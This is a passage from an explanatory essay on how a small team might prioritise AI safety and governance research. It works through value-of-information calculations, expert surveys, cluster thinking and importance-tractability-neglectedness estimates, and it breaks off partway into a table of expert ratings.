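The two tests put Programme C first, whereas expected value at equal probabilities put A first. The team can try C's inspection methods in a real data centre, and the methods would support international cooperation, which Bostrom thought would do more good than harm. Programme A's tests for deception are about as easy to check, but Wei Dai's argument about visible problems casts some doubt on whether safety work on present models does more good than harm. Programme B does worst on the first test, since nobody can try out a theory on designs that don't exist. C comes first only because the two tests ignore how much good each programme would do.

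### Directions that different people can share

Bostrom's list starts from a broadly utilitarian view, which many governments and voters don't hold. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) try to avoid this limitation by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change whatever policy a person already prefers. They don't describe an ideal society or defend one moral theory.

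Bostrom and colleagues propose that people adjust the weight they now give to an objective, such as economic equality, to suit the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. In the simplest case, everybody adds the same fixed amount to their current weight. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a space with an arrow attached to every point. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way that position should move.

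Suppose one government gives international oversight of dangerous technology a weight of 2 out of 10 and another gives it 6, while actual policy stands at 3. The first wants less oversight and the second wants more. If f_Y(X) = X + 2, their preferred weights become 4 and 8. They still disagree about the ideal amount, but both can now support a small increase.

This is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had different implications for every ideology, f_Y would be a mere "lookup table". Bostrom and colleagues think there are patterns, and they group the resulting goals under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency, for example, includes putting more effort into AI safety and preventing races in which developers cut corners to be first. They exclude patterns that nobody would want everyone to follow. If superintelligence gave each of two rivals more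 reason to harm the other, "attack each other more" would be a pattern but not a sensible goal.

Different goals may lead to opposite conclusions about how fast to develop AI. People who care a great deal about their own survival may want superintelligence early enough to extend their lives, while those who care mainly that humanity eventually reaches its potential can wait.

Agreeing on a goal may not tell anyone which actions serve it. Bostrom and colleagues want to avoid catastrophic failures of global coordination, which almost everyone would support. One way they mention is to improve international institutions gradually. Another is to follow a path of development that gives a single actor enough power to stabilise the world by itself. These are very different policies. They also say that their list of goals may be incomplete, and a reader complains in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for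 Superintelligent AI* that it is unclear what share of the key goals they think they have found.

### Asking specialists about goals

Another way to choose goals is to ask people who know the field. The think tank Rethink Priorities did this in October and November 2022, in a survey that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) report in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* that they approached 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and that 107 replied.

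The survey defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. In global health, a comparable goal would be developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 such goals and could suggest others. They also estimated the risk and the arrival date of transformative AI, and described their "theory of victory", a high-level plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of such AI well. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* suggests that such a plan should be plausible and sustainable, and should guide action.

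A question about funding a goal doesn't separately measure whether respondents think achieving it would be good or bad. Someone may be unenthusiastic about a goal because they think it would do harm, make little difference or be impossible to achieve. The announcement doesn't include ratings, so readers can't tell from it where respondents agreed. Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder, which was at first available on request and later open to anyone with the link, and set conditions on sharing them.

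The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it took place just before the release of ChatGPT. In a comment on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, a team member warned that later events had greatly changed the work to be done and that readers might notice odd omissions, but still recommended the report as an overview for people who already know the basics.

Later surveys asked about more concrete measures. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), researchers asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 statements on what companies building AGI should do, and 51 replied. Agreement reached 98% on the most popular statements. Summarising the results in *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report that only 16.2% disagreed with even the most disputed practice. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks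 from General-Purpose AI* (2024), at least 91% of experts thought each proposed measure was technically feasible. Experts rated incident reporting the most effective, with 70% to 91% in favour.

These practices do well on Bostrom's first test, because an auditor can check whether a company assessed a model before release. Agreement on them is weaker evidence that they pass the second. A practice can be worthwhile and still do little to reduce existential risk, and people may agree on it partly because it requires little.

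Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) also looked for disagreements. They surveyed European policymakers, researchers and non-governmental organisations using a two-round Policy Delphi, a method in which the same experts answer repeatedly and can respond to the group's earlier answers. The study covered the main tensions in European AI governance, so it doesn't update the 2022 ratings either.

### Why a simple rule can be rational

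People can also simplify how they decide. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) starts from the worry that even ordinary decisions may greatly affect the distant future in ways nobody can foresee. If these effects matter most, people may be unable to decide anything, or may have to put unreasonable effort into every decision.

Their solution relies on a distinction between substantive and procedural rationality. Substantive rationality concerns whether a person's reasons support the option she chose. Procedural rationality concerns how she chose it, given her limited time, information and ability. Someone who follows a good procedure can be rational even if she never works out which option is best. Thorstad and Mogensen argue that heuristics, which are simple rules that leave out some of the available information, are often rational procedures. Karlan (2020) defends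 a similar view, that a perfectly rational adviser would tell people to reason with simple rules instead of complicated ideal ones.

This works better for ordinary decisions than for the team's. A commuter can reasonably ignore how her choice of train affects the next million years, but such effects are the whole purpose of the team's grant.

There is also a statistical case for simple rules, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has done much to popularise. When data are scarce, a method that ignores some of them can predict better than one that uses them all. The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

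expected squared error = bias² + variance.

A method's bias is how far its average answer is from the truth. Its variance is how much its answer changes from one sample of data to another. A simple method usually has more bias and less variance than a complex one.

Suppose a funder supports ten research fields and wants to estimate the value of a typical project in each. In five fields the true average is 2 points above the overall average, and in the other five it is 2 points below. Projects vary a lot around their field's average, with a variance of 36. The complex method calculates a separate average for each field, while the simple method uses the average of all past projects for every field.

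| Past projects per field | Expected squared error, separate averages | Expected squared error, single average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36/2 = 18 | 2² + 36/20 = 5.8 |
| 20 | 36/20 = 1.8 | 2² + 36/200 ≈ 4.2 |

When each field has two past projects, the single average is far more accurate, although it is certain to be wrong about every field, but the separate averages are more accurate once each field has nine or more. The single average can't be used to identify the best field, so relying on it in practice means not choosing by track record until there are more results.

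### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a broader case for limiting the influence of any one model. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, puts her best guess into every step and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, she looks at the choice from several perspectives, notes which option each one favours, and gives more weight to the perspectives she trusts.

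Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then adjusts the estimate for each doubt. In his illustration, she cuts the vaccine estimate by 50% twice, leaving a quarter. She cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, leaving 1/8,000. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, and estimates about the distant future can easily be that high.

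A cluster thinker may do the same calculation, but she counts the space charity's lead as one uncertain point in its favour. She puts more trust in expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities, which all favour the vaccines. If an argument is very uncertain, she gives no more weight to its claim that one cause is 100,000 times better than to a claim that it is ten times better. Karnofsky calls this "sandboxing". He judges how much to trust a perspective by its robustness, roughly the odds that its conclusion would survive more information and thought. He also requires more robustness from arguments with stranger conclusions.

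One reason is that a single bad guess can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Karnofsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. The case depends on ten conditions, each of which Hanson thought 50% to 80% likely. If they are independent and all 80% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 11%. If one of those estimates should have been 0.001%, the chance is less than one in 700,000. Karnofsky adds that good forecasting systems usually combine several models, and that a model which disagreed with the others by a factor of ten billion would probably contain a coding error. He also thinks expert opinion often indicates which conclusion the arguments nobody has considered will support.

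Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for exploring a subject, because it produces new ideas and makes assumptions easy to criticise, and he thinks the world needs more of it. He admits that he at first resisted several ideas he later came to consider extremely important, including views about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying. A strict cluster thinker might likewise have dismissed existential risk from AI.

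Cluster thinking also has a problem similar to that of dividing up scenarios. Expert opinion and an organisation's reputation may rest on the same few facts, so the result can depend on whether someone counts them as one perspective or two. And because experts disagree so widely about AI, their opinion gives a cluster thinker little guidance.

### Do rules that worked before work here?

DiGiovanni objects to both of these defences of simple rules in a forum post, *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* Karnofsky observed that following common-sense morality often has unexpectedly good results. DiGiovanni asks why success on a local scale should carry over to effects on the whole long-term future. He thinks people's intuitions about which procedures work are extremely unreliable on that scale. He also calls bias and variance irrelevant when the problem is that the model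 has left something out.

Karnofsky partly concedes the point about scale. His GiveWell essay associates sequence thinking with the deep understanding needed for good predictions in radically unfamiliar situations, where familiar patterns may not hold.

The best reply is that detailed models have no record of success with the distant future either. Their steps and numbers also come from familiar cases, and there are more of them to get wrong. In the example of the funder's ten fields, suppose both methods miss a factor that lowers the true value of every project by 10 points. With two past projects per field, this adds 100 to both average errors, raising them to 118 for the detailed method and 105.8 for the simple one. Variance still matters, since the simple method is still more accurate, but its advantage is now small compared with the error that both methods share. If the missing factor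 affected some fields much more than others, it could also change which field is best, and neither method would reveal this.

The reply therefore supports preferring a simple rule to an elaborate guess, but it doesn't show that following the rule leads to good choices. Some philosophers conclude from unawareness that no ranking is justified. The team can still use past experience for the familiar parts of its problem, such as whether six people are likely to finish a project in three years or whether companies tend to adopt tests designed by outsiders. It has no such experience to help it estimate how much an adopted test would reduce the risk of extinction.

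## When more strategic analysis is worth its cost

Under any of these rules, the team still has to guess how much good each programme would do. It could spend part of the grant on improving those guesses, for instance by studying whether present methods are likely to lead to human-level AI. But each month of study takes a month away from Programmes A, B or C, so the study has to improve the choice by more than the lost work would have been worth. Decision theorists measure this improvement as the value of information, which is the expected value of the best choice someone can make after learning something, minus the expected value of the best choice they can make now.

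### The price of an answer

With the three scenarios equally likely, the team chooses A and expects a payoff of 5. If it could learn for certain which scenario would occur, it would choose A in scenario 1, B in scenario 2 and C in scenario 3, for payoffs of 10, 9 and 6. Before learning the scenario, it would expect the average of these, 8.33, so the information is worth 8.33 − 5 = 3.33.

If a programme's payoff is proportional to the money spent on it, a team that spends a fraction x of its grant on finding out for certain expects a payoff of (1 − x) × 8.33. This is more than 5 as long as x is below 40%, so certain knowledge would be worth more than 14 months of the team's three years.

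No real study would be that conclusive. A study with a 20% chance of revealing the scenario and an 80% chance of revealing nothing raises the expected payoff to 0.2 × 8.33 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.67 before its cost. The team should spend at most about 12% of the grant, or four months, on it.

The same calculation gives the value of answering a narrower question. If the team learns that scenario 2 holds, it chooses B and gets 9. If it learns that scenario 2 doesn't hold, the other two are equally likely, and A has an expected payoff of 7. The average is 9 × 1/3 + 7 × 2/3 = 7.67, a gain of 2.67.

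| Question the team could settle | Choice if yes | Choice if no | Gain in expected payoff | Most it should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does scenario 2 hold (late arrival, new methods)? | B | A | 2.67 | 35% of the grant |
| Does scenario 1 hold (early arrival, present methods)? | A | B | 2.33 | 32% |
| Does scenario 3 hold (agreed slowdown)? | C | A | 0.67 | 12% |

An agreed slowdown would matter enormously to the world, but answering the question about it is worth only a quarter as much to the team as answering the question about scenario 2. This is because A does fairly well in a slowdown anyway, so the team loses little if it gets that question wrong.

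A finding has no value for setting priorities if it would not change any choice. Suppose a study of the history of arms-control treaties would change the team's probability for scenario 3 from one third to either 25% or 42%, with the remaining probability divided equally between the other two scenarios. C is better than A only when the probability of scenario 3 is above 43%, so the team would choose A whatever the study found.

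These prices assume that the scenarios are equally probable, which the team can't defend. But if its members agree only that each scenario has a probability of at least 20%, knowing the scenario for certain is still worth at least 22% of the grant. (The value is lowest when scenario 1 has a probability of 60%, because the team would then choose A anyway and would usually be right.) People who disagree about which programme to fund can therefore still agree to pay for a decisive study, if anyone can design one.

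### Thinking, and what to find out first

People can also improve a choice by thinking harder about what they already know. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a measure for judging whether a program should keep calculating. The value of a computation is the expected value of the action chosen after it, minus the expected value of the action that looks best now, minus the value lost through the delay. A chess program with only one legal move should play it at once, since calculation could not change the move.

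Suppose the team reviews its estimate of A's payoff in scenario 1, currently 10, and the review is equally likely to change it to 8 or 12. At 12, the team keeps A, with an expected payoff of 5.67. At 8, A's expected payoff drops to 4.33 and the team switches to C, at 4.67. The expected payoff with the review is therefore 5.17, compared with 5 without it, which justifies spending up to five weeks of the whole team's time. B's payoff of 9 in scenario 2 may be just as uncertain, but it isn't worth reviewing, because even if it rose to 11, B's expected payoff would be only 4.67 and the team would still choose A.

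Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by valuing each computation as if the program would act immediately afterwards. This can end deliberation too early. For example, if two reviews each took 0.6 off A's payoff in scenario 1, neither would change the choice by itself, but together they would put C ahead. Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, which brings back the regress of deciding how long to spend deciding, so the estimate has to be quick.

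When every part of a project must succeed, Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends starting with whatever yields the most information per unit of time, rather than with the easy parts, as people are often tempted to do. Discovering early that one part fails saves the time that the later parts would have taken.

Suppose Programme C needs a device that detects forbidden training runs, and a government that will admit inspectors. The device takes 12 months to build and has a 90% chance of working. Finding out whether any government is willing takes two months, and there is a 65% chance that one is. (The figures come from an example of Steinhardt's, with months in place of hours.) If the team builds the device first, it will finish both parts or give up after an average of 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 months. If it approaches governments first, the average is 2 +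 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 months.

For longer projects, Steinhardt sorts the parts by ln(1/p)/T, where p is a part's chance of success and T is the time it takes. This is the rate at which failures turn up if they are equally likely at every moment of the work. If a failure shows only at the end of a part, sorting by (1 − p)/T gives the best order. The two rules usually agree, but for a half-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance, the first rule puts the long task first and the second puts the short one first.

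Steinhardt also advises running a quick test of every part before finishing any of them. A researcher who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and look at them before building the rest. He reports making little progress for more than a year before he worked this way, then finishing a project every four months on average, though he changed other habits too. There is some broader evidence that exploration helps in science. Simulations in *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of scientific laboratories, suggest that the laboratories would have produced substantially less, and earned fewer citations, if they had not explored.

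The premises of an AI strategy rarely fail as clearly as ideas tested in a laboratory do. If one government turns inspectors away, the team learns something about that government and that proposal, but little about inspection in general. Steinhardt makes the same point about experiments, where one failed attempt may cover only a thousandth of the ways to carry out an idea.

### Barrett's method for global catastrophes

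Value-of-information calculations normally need payoffs in a common unit such as money, which is awkward when the loss is civilisation. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids the problem by measuring only how much an option reduces the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.)

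He asks how expensive research could become before it stopped improving that ratio. Let R₀ be the reduction in risk from the option that looks best before the research, and c₀ its cost. Let R₁ and c₁ be the same quantities for the option that looks best afterwards. The most that the research is worth, w, makes the two ratios equal:

R₀ / c₀ = R₁ / (c₁ + w), so w = c₀ × R₁/R₀ − c₁.

If the old choice would cut the risk by one in a million for $10 million, and the new one would cut it by two in a million for $12 million, the research is worth up to $8 million. Barrett's full formula averages w over thousands of simulated cases, because nobody knows the costs and reductions in advance.

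Barrett's illustration compares two protections against asteroids and comets. A programme to track and deflect asteroids costs $7.5 billion over 30 years, and a year's supply of cheap food for seven billion people costs $1.8 trillion. When he counts only impacts from space, tracking reduces the risk about 20 times as much per dollar as food. But stored food would also help people survive a nuclear war, and when he includes that risk, food reduces the total risk about 2.5 times as much per dollar as tracking. Perfect information is worth $400 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second. He stresses that the model is only notional, but it shows how someone who studied impacts alone could have refined the estimates for years and still recommended the wrong measure.

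The $400 million figure is harder to accept. In that case, Barrett's model gives a 99.9% probability that tracking is the better buy, so further research would almost never change the choice, and its value under the ordinary definition would be close to zero. His formula can give research a positive value even when it isn't expected to change which option is best. That would make sense if the results also affected how much of an option to buy, but here the choice is between fixed packages.

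Barrett lists other difficulties. No single well-funded body exists mainly to reduce catastrophic risk, and the model can't include every way one catastrophe makes another more likely. He suggests starting with a broad, shallow model of all the risks, then using value-of-information estimates to decide which parts to model in more detail.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Barrett co-founded, supports risk and decision analysis in principle but calls it "somewhat controversial in our own minds" in *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*. GCRI's *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* adds that some decisions are clear without any numbers, such as turning off the lights when leaving a room. Numbers matter more when resources are scarce, as they are for the team. The same paper warns that decision-makers commission many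 ordinary risk analyses because they want to use them, whereas analysts of global catastrophes often start work out of their own concern and may have no client waiting for the answer.

### Conditional trees

Barrett's method estimates the value of answering a question, but someone still has to think of the questions. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find events that would be informative about the risk of human extinction from AI. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

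Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by, say, 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot if they did. The interviewee chose the best of these events, gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The result is a simple tree of events that lead towards or away from extinction.

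The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions for a yes or a no. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers shortened the list using these quick judgements and rankings by colleagues standing in for the experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and eleven experts answered random selections of these.

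McCaslin and colleagues scored a question by how much its answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty, on average. They measured uncertainty by entropy. If P is the probability of extinction, the entropy is

H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

Entropy is zero when the probability P is 0 or 1 and highest when P is one half. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 10% and gives some warning event a 20% chance. If the event would raise her estimate to 30%, its absence must lower it to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The entropy of her forecast is now 0.469 bits, and she expects it to be 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.405 bits once she learns whether the event happened. Learning this would remove about 14% of her uncertainty on average.

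No real question came near that figure. The best, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding ineffectively, scored 6.34% on average among the superforecasters. For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues took ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The best of these, on whether OpenAI would announce a solution to superintelligence alignment, scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

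The experts gave extinction an average probability of 16.8% and the superforecasters 0.25%, yet both groups ranked the same event first among the questions for 2030. That event was AI systems shutting many people out of ordinary life, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, or keeping at least 5% of its adults from voting in a national election. Among the other questions, the superforecasters found those about concrete harms most informative, while the experts also valued those about whether AI was aligned with human intentions.

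These rankings rest on very few people. The leading question for 2030 ranked first partly because of one enthusiastic forecaster, and every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it. The shortlist was unreliable too. The experts gave their second-highest score for 2030 to a question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half as a check. The superforecasters had at least thought hard about the subject, since all eight had taken part in an earlier study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

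A high score also doesn't make a question valuable in the sense used for the payoff table, because McCaslin and colleagues measured how much beliefs changed, not how much a decision improved. A warning event might double the team's estimate of the risk and double all nine payoffs with it. This would matter to a government or to a funder setting its total budget, but the team would still rank A first. To use the method, the team would have to ask which events would change the order of the programmes. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points to a further limit: people who disagree often divide up the world in different ways, so answers to a shared list of questions may miss the source of the disagreement.

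In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute opened the four most informative nearer-term questions to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). The first good test will come in 2030, when forecasters can see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted.

### The dispute over strategy research

Writing for Convergence Analysis in 2019, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argued that there was far too little strategy research. They distinguish three levels of research, on values, strategy and tactics, each of which depends on the one before. In their model, research at each level starts slowly because the problems are vague, speeds up as each result suggests new questions, and slows down again once only hard or minor questions remain. New effort should therefore go to the highest level at which new information would still make a large difference. They believed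 that existential risk researchers had settled questions of values well enough but knew little about strategy.

Their essay also explains why Convergence was founded, so they had a stake in its conclusion. But others reached similar views. Carrick Flynn argued in 2017 that AI strategy needed "disentanglement", which means turning tangled, vague problems into questions that researchers can divide up. Few people are good at this, and he thought the field couldn't make good use of many others until those few had done more of it. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought the main obstacle to reducing existential risk from AI was a lack of strategic clarity, because people couldn't tell which goals would lower the risk and which would raise it.

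Muehlhauser doubted that single short papers help much. He wanted thorough reports that give a numerical best guess on a large question, such as when transformative AI will arrive, and he found that the most useful analyses often took one to five person-years. The team's grant pays for 18 person-years. If the team stops other work to investigate, an investigation of one person-year is worthwhile if it has at least a 9% chance of revealing the scenario, but one of five person-years needs a 58% chance. If ten similar teams split the work and all used the answer, the larger investigation would need only a 4% chance. Large investigations therefore make much more sense for a funder or a whole field than for one six-person team.

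*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* makes the bolder claim that even modest gains in information, useful only for plans one to five years ahead, would save a massive number of lives in expectation. A small reduction in risk does save many lives in expectation when billions are at stake, but better information reduces the risk only if somebody acts differently because of it.

One reader of the Convergence essay asked why strategy research should be valuable when people can predict so little in most of the relevant fields. Convergence replied that strategy research is how people would get better at predicting. The payoff table shows that research can be valuable if it is moderately reliable, but not if it is barely better than chance. Suppose a study reports whether scenario 2 holds and is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The team would choose B after a yes and A after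 a no, and its expected payoff would rise by 1.4, about half the gain from a certain answer. If the study is right only 55% of the time, the team should choose A whatever the result, so the study is worthless.

Another complaint is that strategy research has changed few decisions. One commenter saw no sign of organisations doing unusually well, and took this to mean that either nobody was doing such research privately or it wasn't producing results. Another thought that many crucial considerations remained undiscovered, but that researchers had already found nearly all the ones they could reliably find through desk research. He expected progress to look more like executives debating their company's strategy than like Newton working out mechanics. Wei Dai's 2025 argument about visible safety problems counts somewhat against the claim that desk research had little left to find by 2019.

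Rozendal and colleagues reply with two examples, the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might each threaten humanity's survival. Both greatly changed what people worked on, but they are the founding ideas of the field and give little indication of what the next year of research would achieve. Rozendal and colleagues also concede that the world may already have enough strategic knowledge and lack only people willing and able to act on it, in which case the money would do more good if spent on persuading those in power. They also admit that strategy research can do harm, by giving careless or malicious people dangerous ideas, or by exaggerating the uncertainty so that careful people hold back while reckless ones go ahead.

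Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, responded differently to the same uncertainty, advising newcomers to get a feel for the research landscape instead of searching for the single most important neglected problem. This advice suits a student with years to explore better than a team that must commit its grant now. For the team, the objections favour short studies of questions whose answers would make it switch programmes and count heavily against an open-ended search for strategic insight.

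### The evidence dilemma

So far the calculations have treated the cost of a study as money or working time, but AI keeps advancing while researchers study it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which independent experts wrote to inform governments, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before there is good evidence of a risk may adopt measures that don't work or weren't needed. If it waits for strong evidence, it may act too late to prevent the harm.

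The team faces a smaller version of this problem. A one-year study that was certain to reveal the scenario would leave two thirds of the grant and an expected payoff of 8.33 × 2/3 = 5.56, which is better than the 5 expected from choosing A today. But AI arrives early in scenario 1, so a year's delay could do the most harm there. If starting a year late halves what the team can achieve in scenario 1, on top of the smaller budget, the expected payoff falls to (5 + 9 + 6)/3 × 2/3 = 4.44, and even a perfect study is worse than choosing A today. The same is true whenever the delay destroys more than a quarter of the possible good in scenario 1.

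Rozendal and colleagues accepted that people must sometimes act on too little information, particularly when others are about to do something hard to reverse. In 2019 they were reluctant to plan for AI arriving early, because rushed efforts such as raising the alarm without nuance often seemed damaging in the long run. Forecasters who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would give much more weight to the downsides of waiting.

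A team can also act and learn at the same time. Rozendal and colleagues suggest that AI policy concentrate on the near and medium term, where people can still learn from a measure and it is less likely to do lasting damage. The team could start A with five people while the sixth spends the first year investigating whether scenario 2 holds. Suppose that, if it does, everyone needs the second year to retrain and only the third year goes to Programme B. The expected payoff is still 5.5 if the sixth person is certain to find the answer, and the arrangement beats choosing A alone as long as the chance of finding it is above about 36%. But six people rarely retrain completely in a year, and a question that has divided experts for decades may be too hard for one researcher to answer in twelve months.

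## Estimating importance, tractability and neglectedness

A study can tell the team which scenario is more likely, but the payoffs in its table are still guesses. A common way to estimate such numbers is to multiply a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky proposed a qualitative version around 2013. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people who want to do good with their careers, the factors have units that cancel:

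good done per extra unit of effort = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort / extra unit of effort).

Importance is how much good a complete solution would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the harm from an easy problem but only 1% from a hard one. Neglectedness is the proportion by which one more unit of effort would increase the total, so it falls as a field grows.

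The formula could have produced the payoff of 10 for Programme A in scenario 1. Suppose that making present designs safe would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, that doubling the work would solve 10% of the problem, and that researchers have already spent 1,800 person-years on it. The team's 18 person-years add 1% to that work, so they cut the risk by 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 percentage points. If one point of payoff stands for a thousandth of a percentage point, the payoff is 10. For Programme C in the same scenario, suppose that a complete solution would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, that tractability is the same, and that researchers have already spent 900 person-years. The payoff is then 4, because C has a fifth of A's importance but twice its neglectedness.

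The result is less exact than it looks. If past work on A came to 1,950 person-years instead of 1,800, A's payoffs would fall by about 8% in every scenario. With the scenarios equally likely, its expected value would drop from 5 to 4.62, just below C's 4.67. Nobody can measure past work that accurately, because the total depends on whether to include work such as the routine testing that AI companies do before a release.

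The factors may also be related, in which case multiplying a best guess for each gives the wrong answer. If present designs are hard to make safe, research on making them safe matters greatly but seldom succeeds. If they are easy to make safe, the research succeeds more often, but companies would probably have managed without it. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, with an importance of 10 and a tractability of 1% in the hard case, and 2 and 9% in the easy one. The average of the two products is 0.14, but multiplying average importance by average tractability gives 6 × 5% = 0.30. Neglectedness can be misleading in a similar way, since a problem may have few researchers because nobody knows how to start on it.

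### Problems of unknown difficulty

Tractability is especially hard to estimate in research, because people usually learn how much work a problem takes only by solving it. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) assumes that each problem has a fixed but unknown difficulty D, and that D units of effort solve it completely while any less achieves nothing.

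If nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling of effort within a plausible range as equally likely to bring success. D is then log-uniform, meaning that its logarithm is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose a problem needs between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years. After 1,000 years of work, another 100 raise the chance of success by ln(1,100/1,000) / ln(1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. After 10,000 years, another 100 raise it by only 0.14 points, so the more neglected problem looks about ten times as promising.

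However, these are the chances before anyone began. If 1,000 years have passed without success, a third of the original probability is gone and each remaining possibility is 1.5 times as likely. If 10,000 years have passed without success, two thirds is gone and each remaining possibility is three times as likely.

| Work already done | Chance that 100 more researcher-years succeed, judged before any work | The same chance, given that the problem is still unsolved |
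|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researcher-years | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| 10,000 researcher-years | 0.14% | 0.43% |

The advantage of the neglected problem falls from tenfold to about fivefold, assuming that 100,000 years of work would certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under that distribution, a long period without success doesn't mean that a solution is any closer, and the advantage stays at roughly tenfold.

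He then adds the value of a solution. If B is the benefit of having it a year sooner, one more unit of effort is worth kB/z, where

k = p / ln(y/z)

and p is the probability that someone solves the problem by the time total effort reaches y. Cotton-Barratt points out that this matches the three-factor formula, although he did not set out to derive it. B is importance, 1/z is neglectedness and k is tractability. In the example, the crowded problem has a tenth of the neglectedness but twice the tractability, which gives the fivefold difference.

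Because the formula uses a logarithm, even a bad guess about the hardest possible case has little effect. If the upper limit were 10 million researcher-years instead of 100,000, tractability after 1,000 researcher-years would only halve. Cotton-Barratt applies a similar formula to nuclear fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. The expected benefit is $1,000 billion × 0.5 / ($5 billion × 4.6), or about $22 for every dollar. He offers this figure only as a first estimate.

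The log-uniform assumption fails when people know more about a problem's difficulty than it assumes. A problem that includes 1,000 years of routine work can't be solved with less, however clever the researchers are. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 years, much of the probability should be near that figure. Interstellar travel is so far off that doubling today's effort would achieve almost nothing, and a perpetual motion machine is probably impossible. Cotton-Barratt intends the model for cases where no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30% probability. The example slightly exceeds that limit, with a third in each range.

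The adjustment for past failure also assumes that people would recognise a success. This is doubtful for Programme B, because nobody can yet build and test the designs it studies, so someone may already have found the right theory without anyone recognising it.

AI also adds a deadline. Suppose the problem with 1,000 years of unsuccessful work will receive another 9,000 years of work before dangerous systems arrive, regardless of what the team does. An extra 100 years from the team would then raise the total by the deadline from 10,000 to 10,100, improving the chance of a solution in time by only about 0.22%, a tenth of the 2.1% in the table. A field that is small today but about to grow quickly is therefore less neglected than it looks, unless early work makes later work more productive.

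### How experts rate research areas

The team could ask specialists instead of modelling each area. For *Expert Survey* (2025), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores. Neglectedness has no separate score, but the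 tractability score partly reflects it, since $10 million achieves more in a small field.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. These are seven of them:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Importance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
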